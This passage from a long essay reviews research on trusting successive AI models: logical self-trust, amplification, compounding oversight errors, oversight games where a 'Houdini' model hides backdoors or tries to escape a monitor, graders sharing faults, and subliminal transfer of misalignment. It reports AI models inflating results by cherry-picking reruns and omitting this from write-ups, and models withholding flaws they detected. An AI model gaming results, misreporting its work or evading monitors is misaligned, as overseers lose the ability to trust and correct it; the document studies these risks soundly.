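Trusting the judge on each yes-or-no question is not enough either. In another of their examples, a gamble has three possible outcomes, worth 29, −3 and −13. The person deciding gives them probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, and so expects to lose 0.26 on average. This person trusts the judge on every yes-or-no question about the outcomes: if they learn that the judge is at least 70% sure of something, they become at least 70% sure too, and the same holds for any other percentage. But the judge has three possible sets of opinions, and it will take the gamble under any of them. A company that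 checked a grader only on separate questions such as "is this transcript safe?" might therefore miss a problem that arises when the grader weighs several outcomes together.

In other cases the theory allows trust even though Reflection fails. Suppose a grader gives a quarter of models a 100% chance of being safe and another quarter a 0% chance, and is always right about these. It gives the rest a 60% chance, but only half of them are safe. Reflection fails because the team should give a model scored at 60% only a 50% chance of being safe. Yet a team that would otherwise give every model a 50% chance can expect to do at least as well by letting this grader make any decision that depends only on whether a model is safe. The benefit of the accurate 100% and 0% scores outweighs the harm from the slight overconfidence in the 60% scores.

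This last example involves trust about a single question, which is what release teams usually need. For single questions, Dorst and colleagues have proved that willingness to let the judge decide implies Total Trust, but the reverse is only a conjecture. Their account also assumes that the judge uses its probabilities to serve the goals of the person who defers. A later team with different priorities could have excellent probabilities and still make decisions that today's team would regret.

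### A reasoner that learns to trust its later self

Ana may also change her mind about model 5 just by thinking longer about evidence she already has. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this because, like decision theory, it assumes that reasoners know every logical consequence of their beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If the digit is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even though most people don't know the digit and could reasonably give 7 a probability of 10%.

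"Logical Induction" describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them day by day. It works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the algorithm's probability for the statement. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits with limited money to risk and a strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently. If prices stayed too low for a recognisable family of theorems, a trader could keep buying those shares and profit as the proofs arrived. The prices therefore have to reflect the pattern, often long before the theorems are proved.

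A logical inductor that works with Peano arithmetic learns to trust it only in a limited way. For any length that a computer can calculate, however large, it becomes almost certain that no proof of that length or shorter leads to a contradiction, but it never approaches certainty that Peano arithmetic is consistent in general.

It also learns to trust its own later probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a self-trust theorem that says, roughly:

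P(H | P′(H) > p) is at least about p

So even if a logical inductor currently assigns a claim a low probability, it assigns the claim a probability of at least about 95% conditional on later giving it more than 95%.

This is stronger than expecting no change on average. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same work, describes a reasoner that gives a claim a 50% probability and is sure that its later self will learn whether the claim is true and then believe the opposite. On average, it expects its later probability to be 50%, the same as now, but it shouldn't trust that later self.

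The exact rule is false because of self-referential sentences. Let X be the sentence "On Friday, I will give X a probability below 50%." If the reasoner supposes that it will give X 50% or more on Friday, it should be certain now that X is false. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the sharp cut-off with one that rises gradually over a narrow range, so the reasoner supposes only roughly what its later probability will be. If it supposes that Friday's probability will be very close to 50%, it can sensibly give X about 50% today.

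With probabilities, we can also work out what a reasoner should believe about a sentence that refers to its own probability on the same day, like the one Ana faced on Monday. As a logical inductor works through a long series of such sentences, its probabilities move closer and closer to the cut-off, until no efficient trader can tell which side they will land on.

The theorem has serious limits as evidence about overseers. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and does not make decisions, and that its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. The theorem also deals with logical facts, while the safety of model 5 depends mostly on facts about the world. The most important limit for this dispute is that the later self in the theorem is the same algorithm, running exactly as designed, so the result does not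 cover a 20% chance that something has corrupted it.

### Agents that have no wish to change themselves

A theorem about beliefs does not show what an agent will do when it can change itself. Demski and colleagues study this using updateless decision theory (UDT), under which an agent should do whatever it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

One example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a pure loss, but before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. Agents that follow most other theories would want to commit to paying in advance. A UDT agent pays without having committed,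 so it seems to have no need to bind itself. That makes UDT a natural place to look for tiling theorems.

The first theorem covers a version of UDT that chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response for every situation. The theorem assumes that results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on whether the agent rewrote itself to produce it. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof is sound but not very informative, because the agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation and no earlier decision-maker has to trust a later one.

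The second theorem covers a version of the agent that chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can get stuck with a worse outcome. Suppose an agent has to press a red or green button twice, and remembers the rules but not its first choice. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two-thirds sure that it pressed red the first time, it should press red again. Pressing green both times would have earned more, so the agent could gain by rewriting itself to do that.

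Demski and colleagues rule out such traps by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. It follows that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but the theorem assumes much of the trust it was supposed to explain. Demski and colleagues themselves complain that the agent trusts itself because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

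Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its later choice. Suppose model 4 could install an edit that fixes how it will respond to a future request to delete files. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Installing the edit is worth the same as acting identically today and having the later self choose that response anyway.
2. That cannot be worth more than having the later self choose the best response.
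3. Model 4 knows that its later self will choose by the same decision rule, which picks the response that looks best.
4. So leaving the later self alone is at least as good as installing the edit.

Model 4 doesn't need to know which response its later self will choose, so this is a real case of Vingean reflection. But the theorem needs five assumptions. One is that each edit changes only a single future response and triggers no further edits. Another is, in effect, that the agent already estimates the value of its later choice as highly as if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and admit that it almost violates the principle they wanted to respect.

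The agent must also be certain that its later self will follow the decision rule. An overseer who sees a 20% chance of corruption isn't certain, so the theorem doesn't apply. Even when the theorem does apply, it shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change itself. An indifferent agent might still change itself.

*Communication & Trust* is closer to the overseer's situation in this respect, because any action might disrupt the agent's computation. The agent has its own estimate of that risk, whereas self-modifications in the earlier theorems always worked as intended. Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement.

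### Two learners

A natural next step would be to combine UDT with logical induction, but the two do not fit together easily. UDT follows the commitments that an agent's earliest beliefs would have favoured. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation by then, so an agent that followed those commitments would be relying on its least reliable beliefs.

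*Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, and calls this the area with the clearest open problems. It also warns that researchers could solve all of them without learning much about when people can trust AIs, because the theory is mainly about AIs with already fixed values trusting other AIs.

Demski has since made the search for a perfect decision theory a lower priority, hoping to model something closer to what happens at leading AI companies. The current project uses two logical inductors, one representing human progress and the other AI progress. Unlike the self-trust theorem, this setup allows the trusted reasoner to be a different system from the one that trusts it. When one should trust the other is still a research question, and there is no theorem yet that a release team could use.

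An analogy in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* suggests how one learner might come to trust another. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan produces many striking results without proofs, and his colleague G. H. Hardy tries to verify them. After Hardy has checked enough of them, he starts to trust the later ones, even when their proofs would be far too long for him to find. Likewise, if an efficient procedure generates an endless list of theorems, logical inductors learn to believe each new one as it appears.

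The guarantee depends on every statement in the list being a theorem. A successor might answer correctly while people can check its answers and wrongly once they can't, and its early record would look just like Ramanujan's. A logical inductor would lower its confidence after enough failures were discovered. But its guarantees concern only the long run, so they allow any finite number of mistakes. An overseer may be unable to recover from even one bad approval.

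## Using each model to help oversee the next

Hardy could keep checking Ramanujan's results for longer if he had help with the long proofs. An overseer could get this help from the last model it approved. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a training method based on this idea, called iterated amplification. A person works with several copies of the current model on questions the person couldn't answer alone. The developers then train the next version of the model to give the same answers as the group.

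Suppose Ana has to find the biggest risks in a design document that is too long for her to read. She asks one copy of the model about the chapter on passwords and another about the chapter on backups, then combines their answers. The developers train the model to reach her final answer directly. Each copy of the new model can then do alone what used to take the whole group, so Ana and two new copies can handle harder questions. Suppose every group is one person and two copies of the latest model, and the copies are useless at first. The first trained model then imitates the work of one person, the second imitates the work of three people, the third seven, and the tenth 1,023.

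The standard for a good answer comes from how the person splits up the questions and combines the replies, so nobody has to know the right answers in advance.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five small puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model began by answering at random, and learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a hand-written program took the person's place, so the experiments could not show whether people can split up interesting real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged. The experiments also did not test whether an overseer's judgement stays sound as its helpers improve, because the program always split up questions by the same rules.

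### The hoped-for proof by induction

A proof by induction shows that something is true of the first item in a series, and that whenever it is true of one item, it is also true of the next. The hoped-for argument that iterated amplification is safe has this form:

1. The first model is trustworthy.
2. If a model is trustworthy, a person working with copies of it is a trustworthy overseer.
3. If an overseer is trustworthy, the next model it trains is trustworthy.

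It would follow that every model in the series is trustworthy, however capable it becomes.

Steps 2 and 3 require the overseer to trust its own next state. Today's overseer is the release team with model 4, and next year's will be the release team with model 5. Under step 3, today's overseer will produce a trustworthy model 5, and under step 2, the team will still be trustworthy when it uses model 5. The induction therefore assumes, without proving it, that a trustworthy overseer will remain trustworthy after it changes its tools.

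Evidence could support the assumption, but it would have to cover models that don't exist yet. If the team established steps 2 and 3 once for the whole series, it would be reasoning about models whose actions it can't predict. If it rechecked them for each generation, model 5 would help judge whether they hold for model 6.

Christiano described a "gradual inductive process" of this kind in an interview with Filan (2021). As AIs improve, they help people answer harder questions, and the answers become training data for better AIs. He said each check might be manageable because, when an AI derives new facts from old ones, a person who can see what it had established after nine steps will find it much easier to judge the tenth. This helps only if the first nine steps were right, or if someone can still correct them.

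In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) examine a current version of the plan. Agent N works with human researchers to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming, that is, not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues add a requirement for any agent that will do such research. The assessment must also estimate the chance that people will be able to judge the agent's work well enough to assess the generation after it.

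There is already some evidence against a simple version of step 3. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes experiments in which a model learns to match the predictions it would have made with extra context, such as a cue, and then teaches the next version in the same way. The researchers started with a safe model, its own safe outputs and a harmless cue, but over several rounds the model became increasingly misaligned in how it handled harmful requests. This happened in two model families, Qwen3 and Phi-4, and did not require harmful training prompts. So a safe teacher and safe-looking examples do not guarantee a safe student. An overseer who tested every version could presumably have caught this particular drift, since the researchers measured it with standard tests.

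*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses the "weak-to-strong" hypothesis that a capable model trained by a weaker supervisor will outperform that supervisor, despite the supervisor's mistakes. This seems most plausible when the mistakes are scattered. If the supervisor always makes the same mistake, the model may learn it.

### Yudkowsky's objections

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky raised problems for every step of the induction. Christiano replied that these were all legitimate difficulties, but he didn't yet see a reason to be very pessimistic about solving them.

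Yudkowsky's objection to step 2 was that a group of trustworthy parts may not be trustworthy as a whole. The philosopher John Searle imagined a room that gives fluent Chinese answers because a person inside, who knows no Chinese, follows written rules for handling the symbols. Similarly, thousands of honest assistants who each see one small piece of a task could together carry out a plan that none of them understands, so their good intentions would have no effect on it.

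Christiano agreed that trustworthy parts are not enough. He argued that harmful aims result from particular pressures, such as training that selects whatever scores highest. He wanted to start with weak models that contain no such pressure, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. When a commenter accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure, he answered that removing it was the goal.

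Yudkowsky also doubted that such a group could become very capable. If each assistant works for one day, starting out knowing only arithmetic and learning algebra by evening, it is hard to see how the group could invent an advanced method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. Christiano saw this as a disagreement about how far intellectual work can be split up, and he thought that experiments could settle it.

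One commenter found it plausible that large teams of scientists who each worked for a week could match any human intellectual progress. The commenter was more sceptical about scientists with ten minutes each, who wouldn't have time to absorb what the others had learned and so might have to follow rules blindly, like the parts of a computer. This matters for oversight because a verdict on model 5 may depend on the way many pieces of evidence fit together. If no one has time to understand the whole case, dividing it among more assistants may not help.

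Yudkowsky's objection to step 3 was that the model might imitate Ana imperfectly. He thought imitation was a promising idea because a model that imitated her exactly would have her good intentions, whereas ordinary training rewards the properties people can test and may let unwanted extras through. For example, it is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but harder to make sure that it doesn't also use the computer's memory to transmit phone signals. An imperfect imitation would bring this problem back. And it may be harder to imitate Ana perfectly than to outperform her, just as it is probably easier to build a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku than one whose games scholars would mistake for his.

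Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible, but said his plan didn't need it. A smarter overseer would examine how the model thinks as well as what it produces, and developers would search for situations in which the model might behave badly. He conceded that if either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed". He hoped the earlier stages of the induction would produce the smarter overseer, so his defence of step 3 depends on step 2 having worked up to that point.

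On step 1, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to imitate people well enough to start the process would already be dangerously powerful. Developers would then need an aligned AI before they could use the method to build one. Christiano replied in the comments that instead of jumping straight to an extremely intelligent system, developers can train a slightly less intelligent one first and use it to guide the next. At worst, the overseer would then be only a little less capable than the model it trains.

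Christiano seems to have been right on this last point. Language models learned to imitate human writing while still far from superintelligent, so the starting point looks less demanding than it did in 2018. But companies now also train these models extensively by rewarding results, which brings back the problem that exact imitation would have avoided.

### How errors add up

If each step of the induction is only likely to hold, the risk accumulates over generations, as it does for an AI that keeps modifying itself. Suppose the overseer has a 2% chance of approving a flawed successor whenever the current model is sound. If nobody repairs flaws, the chance that the latest model is flawed after n generations is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 18% after ten generations and 33% after twenty.

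Now suppose that later checks have a 20% chance per generation of repairing an existing flaw. In the long run, flaws appear as often as they are repaired, so 2% of the sound share must equal 20% of the flawed share. That gives one flawed generation for every ten sound ones, so about 9% of generations are flawed.

The table compares these cases with two others. In one, a tenth of all flaws affect the checking tools and so permanently block repair. In the other, the only risk is a 2% chance that a single common-cause error is present from the start in every model and every check.

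| Generations | No repair | 20% repair | 20% repair, but one flaw in ten blocks it | One common-cause error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| 20 | 33% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 9% | 24% | 2% |

Flaws that block repair make little difference at first, but in the long run the series is certain to become permanently flawed. If every flaw blocked repair, the figures would be the same as with no repair. An occasional blocking flaw is therefore a moderate problem if only tens of large changes matter, as Christiano expects, but a decisive one if AIs make thousands of changes with separate risks.

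Repair also leaves some danger. Even with 20% repair, there is a 33% chance that at least one of the first twenty successors is flawed, and a flaw lasts five generations on average. That may be acceptable if the flaw is a slight bias in grading, but much less so if a flawed model could do something irreversible before anyone repairs it.

Christiano's essay *Corrigibility* (2017) gives a reason to expect errors in one AI's goals to be corrected in its successors. An AI that simply wants successors with its own goals will pass on any distortion in them. A corrigible AI would want its successors to share the overseer's preferences, even if it had slightly misunderstood them itself, because it would know that the overseer wants the misunderstanding fixed. Christiano compares a series of corrigible AIs to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather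 than along a balance beam, where any misstep could mean a fall.

If each generation adds one unit of error and corrects half of what it inherits, the total never exceeds two units, whereas without correction it would reach twenty after twenty generations. But Christiano accepts that some small changes to an AI could make it stop cooperating with correction, and that a learned willingness to accept correction could fail in unfamiliar situations. Correction therefore helps only with errors that leave the AI willing and able to fix them.

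Whether people can repair a flaw also depends on how far it has spread. If model 4 wrote tests and training examples for model 5 before anyone noticed model 4's flaw, fixing model 4 alone would not be enough. Pu and colleagues recommend tracking, over many updates, whether corrections reach the material that later versions have kept from earlier ones or derived from them. The inherited instruction to skip certificate checks, from the Hyperagents experiment, is an example.

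Gradual changes can also go unnoticed if each model is compared only with the one before it. Suppose reviewers accept any change smaller than 2% on some measure of behaviour, and each model moves 1% in the same direction. Every model would pass, but the tenth would be about 10% away from the original. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed set of safeguards for self-improving systems, therefore measures drift against the first model. This works only if the first model is a good standard, which step 1 of the induction also assumes.

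The team might misunderstand from the start what would make a model safe, and build that misunderstanding into every test. Unlike the other errors, this common-cause error is no more likely in a long series of models than in a short one, and ordinary repair does not fix it, because each check has the same fault as the model. If the chance of such an error were 10% instead of 2%, the overall risk would be at least 10%, however often the team repaired everything else.

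### Testing oversight with games

The 2% and 20% figures are only illustrations. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well weaker models oversee stronger ones. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping oversight, and varied which model played each part.

They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which equally rated players each win half the time and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. They gave each model two Elo ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, and looked at how these changed with general ability. They expected no improvement until a model was good enough to play, then steady gains, then a plateau once it played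 perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern.

They then studied four games closer to real oversight:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers, the Guards, try to identify and vote out one secret Mafia member, who eliminates a player each night. More capable models were better in both roles, but improved faster as villagers.
- **Debate.** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a Guard judges which is right. On a test of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. On another set of questions, ability made little difference to either side.
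- **Backdoor Code.** A Houdini hides a malicious function in a program, and a Guard looks for it. General ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. This was because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, and not because their working backdoors were harder to detect.
- **Wargames.** An AI at a fictional company tries to gain trust and escape while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model decides what happens. More capable monitors did better, but more capable escapees did not.

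Engels and colleagues used the results to predict how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the first Guard in general ability. With the best number of steps for each game, the predicted success rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Even the Debate figure is discouraging, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The predicted rates were generally lower for still stronger Houdinis.

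A 400-point gap is large, however, since Chatbot Arena voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time. A company that checks each model with the previous one will probably face a smaller gap, which is the reason for overseeing in several steps. A trusted model first oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

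More steps make each gap smaller but add another opportunity to fail. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage in a game against a Houdini of equal general ability, and that each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating. The aim is to oversee a model 800 points above the first Guard. According to the formula Engels and colleagues use, the chance of success would be:

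| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |
| 20 | 89% | 9% |

Oversight works much better with four steps than with one, but twenty steps offer no improvement over one. Engels and colleagues proved that in games that overwhelmingly favour the Guard, the best number approaches about one step for every 174 points. If the two sides have even odds at equal ability, a single step is best because the Guard would have less than a 50% chance of winning each step.

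In three of the four games studied, the best number of steps rose with the size of the gap. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, two steps were best for a middle range of gaps, but a single step was best again for larger ones, because Houdinis gained more from general ability than Guards did. So whether a chain of overseers helps depends partly on the task, and a company might do well to choose checks in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the model it oversees.

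These results are rough. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated what would happen over several, assuming that each step's result did not affect the others. They told the models to act as adversaries, which may differ from facing a model that has learned to deceive, and the backdoors were often obvious to people. Newer models have overtaken some of the players, such as GPT-4o, and the balance may have shifted in either direction.

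The success rates also cannot directly replace the 2% in the earlier example, because they describe what happens when the stronger model is trying to get past the overseer. The chance of approving a flawed model also depends on how often new models are flawed. If a check misses 90% of flawed models, but only about one new model in 45 is flawed, a flawed model will be approved about 2% of the time.

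Where one failure means permanent loss of control, Engels and colleagues suggest expressing the long-term risk as a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to 50%. If each generation carries a 2% risk of losing control, the half-life is about 34 generations. A company that released a new generation every six months would reach it in 17 years, and one that released a new generation every month would reach it in under three.

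Other researchers have since worked on how to use such measurements. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that the relationships Engels and colleagues found lack a theory of how to allocate oversight, and proposes one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a complementary method for overseeing a model while it carries out tasks, without changing its training. Company practice seems to lag behind this research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. Companies do use older models to grade newer ones, as Anthropic's system cards show, but this is much simpler than the methods researchers have proposed.

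### When the moved problem is smaller

The error rate may change from one generation to the next. It would fall if each set of AIs made later deference safer, as Redwood Research hopes. If it started at 2% and halved every generation, the total chance of ever approving a flawed model would stay below 4%, however long the series continued. But if it started at 2% and rose by one percentage point each generation, the total chance would reach 49% after ten generations.

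Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect a rise. More capable agents can produce more complex research, which is harder to evaluate, and could misbehave in more ways. Training also rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people miss. Some will be unlike human mistakes. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it.

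They also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose a team starts out 50% confident that model 5 is safe, then runs ten experiments, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the experiments are independent, the team should become 99.9% confident. If all ten rely on the same assumption and amount to a single piece of evidence, it should be only 67% confident. Agents trained on the same data are likely to produce work that is related in this way, and experiments have found that different models tend to make the same errors. The safety assessment could therefore be badly wrong even if every experiment was done correctly.

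In most sciences, later work gradually exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this, because researchers might discover the error only after a misaligned model was in use. A team may therefore have little direct evidence of its own repair rate, since it cannot count the flaws that every check has missed.

How much people add depends on whether their mistakes are independent of their tools' mistakes. Suppose 10% of candidate models have a serious flaw and model 4, acting alone as the grader, misses a fifth of them. The chance of approving a flawed model is then 2% per generation, and with no repair the cumulative risk reaches 33% after twenty generations. Adding human reviewers who miss half of all flaws lowers the chance per generation to 1% if their misses are independent of the grader's. If independent checks also repair 20% of existing flaws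 in each generation, the long-run share of flawed generations is about 5%.

But suppose the reviewers rely on the grader's summaries and so miss every flaw the grader misses, and later checks miss those flaws too. Then having people make the decision doesn't make it any safer, because the error rate is still 2%, nobody repairs the flaws, and the risk after twenty generations is still 33%.

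## What experiments show about people judging with AI help

A release team could work out how far to rely on its human reviewers if those reviewers could tell when AI help was improving or worsening their judgement. No published experiment seems to have followed a real release team through several generations of models, so most of the evidence comes from other skilled workers who use AI, such as programmers and radiologists.

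### How fast programmers thought they were

The clearest comparison between what people believe about AI help and what it does for them concerns speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 experienced programmers for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The programmers worked on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. Each listed real tasks from their project and forecast how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. The programmers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, and when they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

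The programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. AI had actually increased their working time by 19%. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a reduction, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

The programmers reported how long each task took, and those reports contradicted their overall impression. The comparison was fair only because of the coin flip. This gives some support to the view that people can base their trust in themselves on evidence, provided they record the evidence and have something to compare it with.

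The sample of 16 people was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. But the programmers thought their work had taken 20% less time, which is well outside that range.

AI tools have improved a lot since then. In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment in which 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

| Group | Measured change in working time with AI | Plausible range |
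|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16 people) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, from August 2025 (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but considers the new figures unreliable. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

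For an overseer, this difficulty may matter more than the estimates. The comparison with unaided work revealed the programmers' mistake, but people become less willing to make that comparison as they rely more on AI. A release team that always reads transcripts with model 4's help would have the same problem, because it would no longer know how well it could do alone.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier than running an experiment but less informative. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much the value of their work increased ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier results in mind. If so, people adjust their answers once they know about a bias,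 but the adjusted answers may not be more accurate.

Better data reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. So the 2025 slowdown is a poor guide to what current AI does. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and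 that both the investigators and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

### When a grader shares the model's mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes experiments on whether an AI grader makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, which the speed experiments do not address. In one set, Google's Gemma 2 27B model graded about 8,700 answers from each of 38 other models, which ranged from very small to 72 billion parameters.

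The researchers tested whether graders favour models like themselves. Any two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers measured similarity by comparing two models' actual rate of agreement with the rate expected by chance, given their accuracy.

A simplified version of the paper's measure compares how often two graders agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. Suppose each grader judges 90% of transcripts correctly. With independent mistakes, both would be right on 81% of transcripts and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 96%, both must be wrong on 8%. Their agreement is then 14 percentage points above the expected 82%, out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of about 0.78 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. The paper's measure also uses the probabilities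 that models assign to each possible answer.

Even after allowing for accuracy, the researchers found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. They also found that more capable models tended to make mistakes more similar to each other's. Anthropic observed that Mythos 5.1 was slightly lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's. This may be a related bias, although the label alone was enough to produce it.

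In the example, a second grader with independent mistakes catches 90% of the first grader's errors. The similar grader catches only 20%, but it agrees with the first grader much more often than the independent one does. A team without known answers could easily take the 96% agreement as a sign that its checks are working. Grading answers to exam-style questions is different from looking for hidden aims, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The basic problem still applies, because two graders who share a mistake will agree on it.

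Models may also come to share faults through training data without any reader noticing. Cloud and colleagues (2025), for example, told a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes showed the same obsession, and not only when asked for its favourite animal. Misalignment could also pass from teacher to student through this "subliminal learning", even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, but successive models from one company may well share a base.

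If model 4 wrote training data for model 5 and then graded model 5, model 5 could inherit one of model 4's faults and model 4 could fail to detect it. People could not prevent this common-cause error by reading the data more carefully.

It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in a small open model. Another group found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original model unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern for companies that retrain the whole model. However, the paper's experiments were mainly on open models, because OpenAI does not disclose the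 details of the training service that Cloud and colleagues used for the GPT models.

### Write-ups that oversell the results

Release teams often read an AI's account of an experiment before they look at the data, and many people who rely on the results will read nothing else. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new training technique. Each model received 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch compared their results with a technique that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

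On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But Sol's technique made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch allowed for this and left out improvements that didn't count. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance at all.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. This can make a useless method appear to work. If luck typically moves a score up or down by one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

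The write-ups contained few outright falsehoods, but they described the new mechanisms in detail without making clear that they had little effect, and gave little credit to the earlier work they drew on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorised, but its write-up gave no source for the idea.

Owen and Bye noticed all this because they already knew the human result, could read the models' reasoning and had time to check each claim. They did not test how many readers would have believed the write-ups, so the case shows only that a misleading report can be hard to catch by looking for false statements. It also suggests that AI help may save an overseer less time than it seems to, since someone has to redo part of the AI's work to know whether to believe it.

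### When AI help made people better at checking

Other experiments have found that people check work better with AI help. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who read the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people without them. The criticisms also helped people find flaws in summaries that others had deliberately written to mislead. But the researchers found signs that models could detect some flaws that they left out of their criticisms.

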